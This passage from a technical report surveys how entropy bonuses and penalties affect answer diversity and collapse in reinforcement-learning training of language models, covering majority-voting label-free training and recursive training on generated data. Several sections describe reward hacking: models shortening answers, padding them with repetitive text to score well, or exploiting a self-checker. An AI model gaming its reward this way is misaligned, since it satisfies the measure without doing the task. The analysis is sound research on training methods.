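log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q).

Here Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is how the policy divides that total among the correct answers, and u is an even division. The penalty depends only on q, so it does not reward the policy for moving probability to wrong answers.

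In effect, each update weights the correct answers by (1 − τ)q + τu, where q is an answer's current share among the correct answers and u is an equal share. At τ = 0.2, a value that Lochab and colleagues used for language models, shares of 57%, 29% and 14% become weights of 52%, 30% and 18%. The penalty's push on a correct answer's score is proportional to u − q. As one of three correct answers becomes rare, this difference stays near one third, while the push from an entropy bonus fades to zero. A real model cannot list its correct answers, so UCPO estimates these weights from the correct rollouts in each group, and it still can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

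In the small environment, UCPO spread probability almost evenly across the correct outputs and put almost none on the wrong ones. The next table shows results for language models trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, given as pass@1 / pass@64 and averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with ordinary bonus | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 41.6% / 75.0% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
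| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 31.4% / 69.0% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 was about the same as with GRPO on the two larger models but two points lower on the smallest, so the added variety sometimes came with lower accuracy. The ordinary bonus improved both measures with one model but lowered pass@1 by 2.7 points with another. UCPO's largest gain on a single contest was 13.3 points of pass@64, on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, which amounts to four of the 30 questions.

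Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that did not appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO, 0.154 with the ordinary bonus and 0.215 with UCPO. Correct solutions were therefore less varied with the ordinary bonus than with no bonus, which is strong evidence that maintaining overall entropy need not maintain variety among correct solutions.

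### Differential smoothing and the cost of a bonus

Gai and colleagues reach a similar remedy from the side of the reward. Their analysis first treats an entropy bonus as an extra reward of −γ log π_base for each answer, where π_base is the model before training. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum is proportional to

π_base^(1 − γ/β) × exp(r/β).

The bonus shrinks the exponent on π_base, which flattens the base model's preferences among all answers. For example, a base model might give 60% probability to a single correct answer and 1% to each of 40 wrong ones. With β = 0.5 and no bonus, training raises accuracy to 92%. With γ/β = 0.5, accuracy ends at 59%, because the many rare answers that gain from the flattening are all wrong. If only the correct answer receives the bonus, accuracy is 93%.

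Differential smoothing applies this idea in GRPO. It subtracts γ_p log π from the advantage of a correct answer and adds γ_n log π to that of a wrong one. On the number puzzle Countdown, Gai and colleagues set γ_p to 0.03 and γ_n to 0.01. This adds 0.6 to the advantage of a correct answer with a log-probability of −20, and 0.3 to that of a more likely one at −10. For wrong answers with the same log-probabilities, it subtracts 0.2 and 0.1, so less likely wrong answers receive a larger penalty.

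Gai and colleagues prove that for any setting of the ordinary bonus, some setting of differential smoothing is at least as accurate and at least as diverse among correct answers, without moving further from the base model. The proof assumes that the true reward of every answer is known during training. The printed inequality for diversity is reversed under the paper's own definition, apparently by mistake. The theorem compares the two methods only with each other, so it does not establish that the ordinary bonus does worse than no bonus, a claim the paper supports with argument and experiment.

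The experiments estimated how many distinct correct solutions problems in four tasks have, using 200 problems from each task, and measured how a bonus changed pass@8. The effect of the bonus depended on the task.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
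| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

This pattern makes sense because extra spread lands mostly on wrong answers when a task has few correct ones, and finds new solutions more often as the number of correct answers grows. But the four tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from them that the number of solutions is the cause. The size of the bonus also matters. In the *TRE* experiments, a weight of 0.01 drove accuracy on Countdown almost to zero.

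On mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing improved on plain GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. One comparison with the base model also shows that a test with too few attempts can miss a loss of range. GRPO led the base model by 8.8 points at pass@64 and by 0.7 at pass@2048, but trailed it by 3.8 at pass@8192. Differential smoothing was slightly behind GRPO at pass@64 but remained 1.6 points above the base model at pass@8192. Some of the base model's successes over thousands of attempts were probably lucky guesses, so the reversal may overstate what GRPO had lost.

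### The case for lowering entropy

If much of a policy's entropy comes from its mistakes, lowering entropy should make it more accurate. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer problems and then trained them to lower their token entropy on those answers, without checking whether the answers were correct. According to Dhanakshirur and colleagues, this substantially improved performance in mathematics, physics and coding.

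Minimizing entropy makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose sharpening a policy squares each probability and rescales the results. If there are only two possible answers, a correct answer at 60% rises to 69%, but a correct answer at 40% falls to 31%. A capable model's most likely answer is right more often than wrong, so its average accuracy rises. Rewarding confidence in this way can fail over long training, when nothing outside the model corrects a wrong answer that it already favours.

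Dhanakshirur and colleagues make a stronger case in a different setting, where each training problem comes with one verified solution. Their counterexample has three possible answers, two of them correct. A policy that splits evenly between the correct answers has a loss of log 2 = 0.693, whichever one the demonstration shows. Another policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 62.5%, the other correct answer 12.5% and the wrong answer 25%. Its loss is 0.470, so ordinary imitation favors this second policy even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

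The second policy has the higher entropy, 0.900 nats against 0.693. Adding λ times the entropy to the loss, as in their experiments, reverses the preference once λ exceeds about 1.08. In this example, lowering the entropy removes a wrong answer and keeps both correct ones. They prove a general version for demonstrations that are always correct, provided every answer a policy can give has at least some fixed minimum probability. The proof replaces Shannon entropy with a related measure that approaches a count of the possible answers.

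The experiments bear this out:

| Task and model | No entropy term | Best result | Strongest term tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics, 1.5B | 49.1% | 58.2% (λ = 8) | 58.2% (λ = 8) |
| MBPP, short Python programs, 1.5B | 52.7% | 57.1% (λ = 1) | 53.8% (λ = 6) |
| MATH, competition problems, 7B | 42.0% | 47.2% (λ = 4) | 46.7% (λ = 8) |

These results are averages over five seeds for the first two tasks and three for the last, and the best gains are well outside the variation between seeds. The models decoded greedily, always choosing the most likely next token, so training changed which tokens were most likely and did not just reduce random sampling errors. When the training solutions gave final answers without worked steps, the gain largely disappeared, as the theory would suggest if the gain depends on having several valid routes to an answer.

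Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested only pass@1, so their results do not show whether the models lost correct alternatives. Gai and colleagues' experiments suggest that models can lose them. A term that lowered entropy improved results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but worsened them on Countdown, a task with many solutions. Gai and colleagues call this term an entropy penalty, the reverse of the usage here.

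Lowering entropy is thus reasonable when one good answer per question is enough and either verified solutions or an already reliable model keeps probability concentrated on correct answers. The case for it is much weaker when users need several different solutions or the model is often confidently wrong. The fading gain on MBPP also shows that the weight on entropy reduction needs a limit even when the demonstrations are verified.

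### Collapse among correct solutions

Yu and colleagues define collapse using only solutions that reach the correct answer by valid reasoning. They group solutions that use the same core strategy and compute the entropy over the groups. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of strategies. If a model used three methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time before training and 90%, 8% and 2% afterwards, the effective number falls from 2.45 to 1.46, a retention of 59%. Neither rewording a method nor a rise in accuracy changes this figure.

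They used it to compare six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with 8,000 problems, the same optimizer and one seed for each. The methods' order by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%, and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but averaged 23.4%. At 7 billion, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%. Some of these differences come from a few contest questions, so the order of the methods by accuracy is uncertain.

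The contrast is clearer between two GRPO variants, GTPO and EP-GRPO. GTPO's entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training. EP-GRPO scales advantages by the model's uncertainty. The table compares the two on MATH500.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
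| 3B, EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

At 3 billion parameters, GTPO and EP-GRPO were almost equally accurate, so tracking only accuracy would have missed the difference between them. GTPO had lost far more strategies, and the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts was 7.6 points lower.

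A model with almost no entropy per token kept more than 80% of its strategies. This is possible because the entropy of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so 500 tokens averaging 0.002 nats add up to 1 nat, or about 2.7 effective answers. A few uncertain tokens are enough to preserve several strategies if they determine which method the solution uses.

Every trained model with a reported figure ended with fewer effective strategies than it started with. Methods that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 at 3 billion parameters and 1.00 at 7 billion. Those correlations cover only six and five models, respectively, and Yu and colleagues call them exploratory. After a single pass through the data, the losses were at most about 16%, a mild narrowing compared with the near-total collapse in the small test environment.

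The same experiments were a good test of the covariance formula. Yu and colleagues applied it to the actual changes in logits between successive checkpoints and correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error in size of about 13%. Hao and colleagues found much weaker correlations because they estimated those changes from advantages. But predicting entropy accurately doesn't show whether the lost probability belonged to a mistake or to a second valid proof.

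One run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The drop took 400 steps of a run at least 4,000 steps long, so it counts as a sudden collapse by this report's definition.

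Around the time of the failure, most updates had no reward differences within a group and no tokens that met Clip-Cov's criterion. Yu and colleagues suggest that Clip-Cov had nothing to act on because almost every response failed. Clip-Cov is not an entropy bonus and guarantees no minimum entropy, so the run does not refute the claim that entropy penalties prevent sudden collapse. It does show that a policy trained with a method designed to control entropy can still fail when the problem starts elsewhere, here probably with response length and the loss of reward signal.

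### From tokens to factual claims

The diversity of a model's answers can differ by level of description. If a model is asked ten times why the French Revolution began, token entropy measures how uncertain it was at each word, and a count of distinct phrases measures variety in wording. Grouping answers that mean the same thing measures variety in meaning, and in mathematics, grouping solutions by strategy measures variety in method. Counting the different causes named across the ten answers measures variety in factual claims. If all ten blame the price of bread in different words, the wording is varied but the answers name only one cause.

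Sorting answers into groups cannot increase entropy, so a policy that always produces the same text also has one meaning, one method and one set of claims. Some entropy over whole answers is therefore necessary for every other kind of variety, but it does not guarantee any of them. Outputs can even vary a good deal without depending on the input.

*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the factual claims in language models' answers varied. The study asked 27 models about 155 topics relating to 12 countries, using 200 ways of asking drawn from real conversations. Newer models tended to make more diverse claims than older ones, which is evidence against a steady decline, but nearly all the models were less diverse than a basic web search. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Giving a model retrieved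 documents increased diversity, though by different amounts for different countries.

This comes closest to measuring epistemic compression in deployed systems, but it compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show what reinforcement learning or any entropy term contributed. More variety is also not always better, since some of the range in web search results may come from false claims. The benefit from retrieval suggests that part of the shortfall comes from the information a model draws on when it answers, which an entropy bonus during training would not supply.

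### Entropy calibration

None of these measures determines how much entropy a model should have. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) use a natural standard for models that imitate human text. They compare a model's entropy over the text it generates with its log loss on human text, which is the average surprise of the words people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If its entropy is higher, its text is more random than its log loss justifies and tends towards incoherence, while lower entropy tends to produce repetition.

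Cao and colleagues measured entropy per token and log loss in four families of models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. In models without instruction tuning, entropy kept rising as the generated text grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Entropy rises because errors accumulate: the model occasionally produces a rare token, which makes the text unlike anything it predicts well, and its next predictions become less certain. Since quality declines here while entropy rises, an entropy floor would give no protection, and an entropy bonus would push entropy further in the wrong direction.

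Larger models improve on this only slowly. In a simplified theory, the chance of producing a token that training included only once shrinks with the number of training examples m as

m^(1/α − 1),

where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall off from common to rare. For ordinary text α is close to 1, which makes the exponent about zero. For the code dataset it is about 1.5, which gives −1/3. The measured exponents for calibration error against model size were similar, at around −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model ten times larger has about 11% less error on text and half as much on code. Three datasets are too few to confirm the theory, but the lack of progress on text is plain in the measurements.

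The usual remedy is to remove unlikely tokens when sampling, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This stops the drift, but human writers sometimes choose unlikely words, so the model can no longer produce everything people write. Cao and colleagues measure this loss of coverage as an increase in log loss on human text. Instruction tuning also raises log loss while lowering entropy, and in the largest models entropy has ended up too low.

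Cao and colleagues also prove that the trade-off between stability and diversity is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to the likely entropy of its continuations, which steers the model away from words that would derail it without ruling out every rare word. The procedure requires an accurate predictor of that future entropy, and they consider it impractical, so every method in current use still loses some diversity to keep text stable.

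## Training on the model's own judgement of its answers

A verifier needs a known answer or a test to run, and many questions have neither. Intrinsic rewards replace the verifier with a score computed from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence in an answer or the agreement among several answers. Nothing outside the model then corrects its mistakes, so this kind of training is a hard test of whether an entropy term can prevent collapse.

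Majority voting is the main method. For each question, the model samples several answers, often eight. Those that match the most common final answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a widely used version, assumes that the model's most common answer is usually right.

### The first majority wins

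He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that under majority voting the probability of the initial majority answer tends to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In their analysis, each update maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy. The optimal update multiplies the probability of every response that reaches the majority answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales. If p is the majority answer's total probability, then

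p_new = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each such update adds 1/β to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and nothing reduces them. The table shows two updates with β = 1 for a question whose most common answer is wrong.

| | Before training | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% |
| Correct minority answer | 35% | 21% | 10% |
| Another wrong answer | 25% | 15% | 7% |

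After five updates, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.0% and the correct one 0.6%. If the answer that started at 40% were correct, the same updates would raise accuracy from 40% to 99%.

The proof requires the majority answer to stay the same throughout and each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. The theorem as stated assumes only that the majority answer's share rises at every update, which is too weak because the share can keep rising and still level off at 70%. The stated convergence rate, at which the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) per update, holds only if every update reaches its optimum. At β = 1, the remaining probability then falls by 63% per update near the end, compared with about 6% if each update covers a tenth of the distance.

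He, Zuo and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts each. In each case the same answer stayed the most common throughout, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Their main experiments used only eight rollouts per question, which makes the vote much noisier. In the example above, a correct answer at 35% wins a vote of eight outright about 26% of the time. Early in training, the most common answer can therefore lose a close vote, whether it is correct or wrong.

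In the limit, the policy always gives the same final answer, but the responses that lead to it keep their original relative probabilities. Token entropy can therefore stay above a floor even when that answer is wrong.

### The same update with an entropy bonus

The theorem does not cover entropy bonuses, but the same algebra extends to them. The derivation here is this report's own. Add τ times the entropy over final answers to the objective for each update, and let L be the logarithm of the majority answer's probability divided by that of any one rival. The optimal update changes L to

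L_new = (β × L + 1) / (β + τ).

Without an entropy bonus, L grows by 1/β at every update, where β is the KL weight. Adding the bonus makes L level off at 1/τ, its value at the softmax optimum, and β then affects only how quickly L gets there.

With β = 1 and τ = 0.5, the wrong majority answer rises from 40% to 54%, then to 63%, and settles at 79%. The correct answer and the other wrong answer settle at 11% each. Entropy ends at 0.67 nats instead of zero, so the bonus prevents collapse into a single answer. The wrong majority answer is still the most likely, and no positive τ changes that, because 1/τ is always above zero. At τ = 2, it settles at 45% and the others at 27% each.

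The bonus also erases useful information. Before training, the model assigned 35% to the correct answer and 25% to the other wrong one, but at the end the two are equal. A noisy vote might still rescue the correct answer, but it is just as likely to favor the other wrong one. At τ = 0.5, each wins a vote of eight outright in about one of every 350 groups.

Some intrinsic rewards directly favour low entropy, H. A bonus on the same entropy then offsets the reward. With a reward of −H and a bonus of τH, the total is −(1 − τ)H, which sharpens the policy if τ is below 1 and flattens it if τ is above 1.

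### A rise and then a fall

In their main experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority voting and once with rewards based on the true answers. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three contest benchmarks. Then its reward kept rising while its benchmark accuracy fell. Its entropy also fell faster than in the true-answer run.

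They next varied four settings, one at a time, to see whether better tuning would prevent the decline:

- Sampling temperature: at 0.6 and 0.8, the accuracy of the majority answers became unstable. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak than at 1.0.
- Updates per batch: with 64 updates from each batch of 64 questions, the model collapsed within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable choice.
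- Rollouts per question: with 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data.
- KL penalty: a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training noisier.

They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that SRT, an earlier majority-voting method, also improved at first but collapsed in longer runs, and that filtering the training questions by how consistently the model answered them only delayed the collapse.

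The KL test was weak. If the penalty's reference is the model before training, then by the formula above, the log-odds can rise by a total of 1/β over all of training. At β = 1, the wrong answer in the example would stop at a probability of 64%. At β = 0.005, the log-odds could rise by 200, which is effectively no limit. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, though it would also have limited learning.

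None of these experiments included an entropy bonus. The default settings had no entropy term or KL penalty, and the tuning covered only the four settings above. The conclusion that an entropy bonus would also fail therefore rests indirectly on the algebra and on the temperature results, since a higher temperature also makes the sampled answers more varied. The clearest temperature result comes from self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions far from uniform. At a temperature of 1.2, entropy stayed high throughout, but benchmark scores and the accuracy of the most confident answers were lower than at 1.0.

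### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

The same model failed in different ways under different intrinsic rewards, each with its own tuned settings.

| Intrinsic reward | What scores well | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
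| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The probability reward favours short answers because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred such tokens have 0.003%. The two entropy rewards use averages, which a model can improve by adding predictable text. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.3. Adding 150 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.08 without improving the answer.

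An entropy bonus on tokens might counter repetition, since repeated text has low entropy. It is less suited to the slow decline under majority voting, where the reward depends on the final answer and not on how predictable the text is. Self-certainty was a partial exception to the general rise and fall, since its performance stayed stable with different numbers of rollouts but hardly improved.

### Why accuracy ends below its starting point

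The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. Suppose a model's single answers are right 20% of the time and its majority answers are right on 30% of questions. If the model's answers to every question converged to the initial majority answer, accuracy would rise to 30% and stay there, but in the collapsed runs it fell far lower.

He, Zuo and colleagues track this with reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals the reward a verifier would give. If eight answers include three that agree on a wrong result, one correct answer and four scattered errors, only the scattered errors get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight agree on the wrong result, it is zero. Variety among the answers limits the damage from a wrong majority. They count a model as collapsed when reward accuracy drops below 1%, which means its answers are wrong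 and nearly unanimous on almost every question, including those where the majority was right at first.

The majority answers must have changed on those questions, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. They probably changed because the policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so sharpening it on one changes its answers to others. Ding's account of models that end up giving the same answer to everything fits this explanation.

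Shared parameters can also help. After the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority voting on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, 68.1% of its single answers were right. Before training, the model's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right on only 50.8% of the questions. This gain of about five questions would have been impossible if every question had kept its original majority answer.

Training on one problem at a time rarely changed whether the model's answer was correct. The team trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model stayed right or stayed wrong and just became more confident. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

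### When collapse does not follow

He, Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on training subsets of different sizes. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. With 32 problems, the model's answers to nearly every training question soon agreed with one another, but its accuracy on other questions did not fall. A loss of variety on the training questions is therefore not enough to cause a general decline.

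The researchers suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. When they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model converged on wrong answers to those problems but improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These gains cannot come from learning the answers, but may come from more general habits, such as finishing a solution in the right format.

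This makes test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it has to answer, a relatively safe use of majority voting. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on that contest and on AIME 2024 without a later fall. Training was limited to 600 steps, so it is unclear whether small sets prevent collapse indefinitely.

The starting model also matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's worked solutions kept reward accuracy above 80% throughout training. The corresponding base model fell to nearly zero by step 200, and a base Llama model failed by step 40. In both families, the base model started with more entropy than the fine-tuned version and collapsed sooner, so high initial entropy did not prevent collapse. This does not show what raising entropy within one model would do, because the fine-tuned models also knew more about the task. The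 team attributes the difference to confidence tracking correctness better in the models that lasted. Larger models did not last longer; Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B.

### Adding novelty and entropy

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tested an entropy bonus in label-free training. Their method, EVOL-RL, adds a novelty reward, a token-level entropy bonus and a looser upper clipping bound to majority voting. Novelty measures how little a response's reasoning resembles that of the other responses. Majority answers receive rewards between 0.5 and 1 and minority answers between −1 and −0.5, with higher rewards for more novel responses within each range. Even a correct minority answer therefore receives a lower reward than any majority answer.

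The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, which was not in either training set, as pass@1 / pass@16.

| Added to majority voting | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 5.5% / 30.0% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| Nothing (TTRL) | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| Novelty | 12.5% / 37.4% | 9.2% / 32.2% |
| Novelty and entropy bonus | 11.4% / 31.3% | 8.1% / 31.1% |
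| Novelty and looser clipping | 14.7% / 34.3% | 6.6% / 27.8% |
| Entropy bonus and looser clipping | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| All three (EVOL-RL) | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |

Adding the entropy bonus to novelty lowered all four scores with ordinary clipping but raised all four with looser clipping. In training on AIME 2024 with looser clipping, the bonus raised pass@16 from 27.8% to 42.0%. The bonus probably keeps rare answers available, but ordinary clipping limits how much the reward can reinforce them.

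These results suggest that entropy terms can sometimes stop a loss of range. Training on AIME 2024 with majority voting alone reduced pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 18.5%, whereas majority voting with the bonus and looser clipping raised it from the same starting point to 37.4%. The test has only 30 questions, so the gap between the two methods is about six questions. But the full method also beat TTRL on pass@16 in every comparison Zhou and colleagues made between the two, across five benchmarks, three training sets and two model sizes.

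In a matched comparison on MATH-500, three other label-free methods, EMPO, Co-Reward and ECHO, improved pass@1 on AIME 2024 but lowered pass@16 from 32.4% to between 25.9% and 31.6%. EVOL-RL raised pass@16 to 43.2%.

The bonus did not prevent entropy from falling sharply at first, along with response length, under both TTRL and EVOL-RL. Entropy, response length and accuracy later recovered under EVOL-RL, while entropy stayed low under TTRL.

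Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one minority answer was right on training questions where the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The questions with wrong majorities may differ between the two methods by step 105, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that EVOL-RL kept producing correct minority answers, without which a noisy vote cannot overturn a mistake.

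The algebra above predicts that an entropy bonus leaves a wrong majority in place, so EVOL-RL's higher pass@1 needs another explanation. Because the model's parameters are shared across questions, learning on those with correct majorities may improve its answers to others. EVOL-RL may also improve exploration in general. The same three additions also helped when training used true answers, raising pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7, so much of the benefit may not come from correcting false majorities. The theorem in the EVOL-RL paper does not settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that the reward already identifies correct answers.

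These experiments also do not show whether EVOL-RL prevents the eventual collapse or only postpones it. The comparison of minority answers ends at step 105, about a tenth of the way to the point where the most stable majority-voting run failed. One of the training sets had only 30 questions, well within the range where He, Zuo and colleagues found no collapse even without an entropy term.

### Signals from outside the answer

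A more direct remedy is a reward that can favor a minority answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In Countdown, for example, the model can check whether an expression reaches the target with simple arithmetic. He, Zuo and colleagues trained models on 4,000 Countdown problems and had each model check its own expressions in a separate step. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy continued to rise. Self-checking did much better than the trajectory-level entropy reward.

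The paper classes this as an external reward, although the model judges its own answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%. A calculator or a program test would be a safer check because its results do not change as the policy changes.

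Where no such test exists, a second model can supply the reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) scores each response by the probability a separate verifier model assigns it. This needs no reference answer or vote, so it also works for open-ended instructions. More capable verifiers gave better results, and a verifier with random parameters did worse than every trained one. This indicates that the benefit came from the verifier's knowledge and not just from regularizing the training.

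## Recursive training on generated data

In recursive training, each generation of a model learns partly or wholly from the output of the one before. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, because generated text is easy to produce, and sometimes by accident, because the web pages they collect contain more and more of it. Majority voting also trains a model on its own output but rewards agreement, whereas plain recursive training has no reward. Each model only imitates the last one, so any narrowing comes from errors in the copying.

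Research on this problem, known as model collapse, largely starts from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on its own output, and its performance declined. They argued that such models lose rare events and end with all their probability on a single outcome. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: a finite sample misses rare events, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit the model allows.

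Most of the studies below measure quality by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token on real text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as one choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

A toy example separates the loss of spread from the loss of accuracy. It covers only the error from finite samples and does not model any real training run.

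In a simple example, the real data follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each generation draws N samples from the current model and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the old mean, so the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/N) each time. With N = 100, it falls to 0.99^100 = 0.37 after 100 generations. The median variance is lower, about 0.13, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average. Expected entropy falls from 1.42 nats to 0.41.

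The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so an entropy floor is also a floor on the variance. Suppose, for simplicity, that the floor holds the variance at exactly 1. Entropy then stays at 1.42 nats, but each refit on N samples still shifts the mean by a random amount with variance 1/N, and later refits don't correct the shift. The expected squared error of the mean after t generations is t/N. With N = 100, the typical error is one standard deviation after 100 generations and two after 400.

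The floor makes this drift worse in the long run. It preserves the spread but provides no information about the correct centre, so the expected squared error grows without limit. Without the floor, the steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared error never exceeds 1.

Real data supply that information. If 10 of the 100 samples in each generation come from the real distribution, each refit keeps only 90% of the previous error. The expected squared error v settles where v = 0.81v + 0.01, which gives a typical error of 0.23 standard deviations. Error also stays bounded if each model is fit to a pool of all earlier samples, including the original real ones. New batches then move the average less and less, and the typical error levels off at 0.13 standard deviations, even though real samples make up only 1% of the pool by generation 100.

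| Rule, with N = 100 | Expected variance after 100 generations | Typical error of the mean after 100 generations | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance refitted each time | 0.37 | 0.80 | Approaches 1 |
| Variance held at 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| Variance held at 1, 10% fresh real data | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Variance held at 1, all earlier samples kept | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyze a close parallel with a finite set of options, in which a model draws N samples and uses their frequencies as its next set of probabilities. They measure diversity as the chance that two independent draws differ, 1 − Σp². Expected diversity is multiplied by (1 − 1/N) at every step, and with a fixed N the process ends at a single option chosen by chance. With unlimited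 samples and a perfect fit, each generation would reproduce the previous distribution exactly.

Zenil and colleagues also show how much real data is enough. If a share α of each update comes from the real distribution, the initial error is multiplied by 1 − α each time. It eventually disappears if the shares add up to infinity, even if they fall towards zero. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on remove the whole error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it. With sampling noise, the error vanishes if N × α also grows without limit, where N is the number of samples per update, though this condition is sufficient rather than necessary. A constant 10% of 100 samples does not meet it, and in the toy example the error settles at 0.23 instead of zero.

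### Replacing data and keeping it

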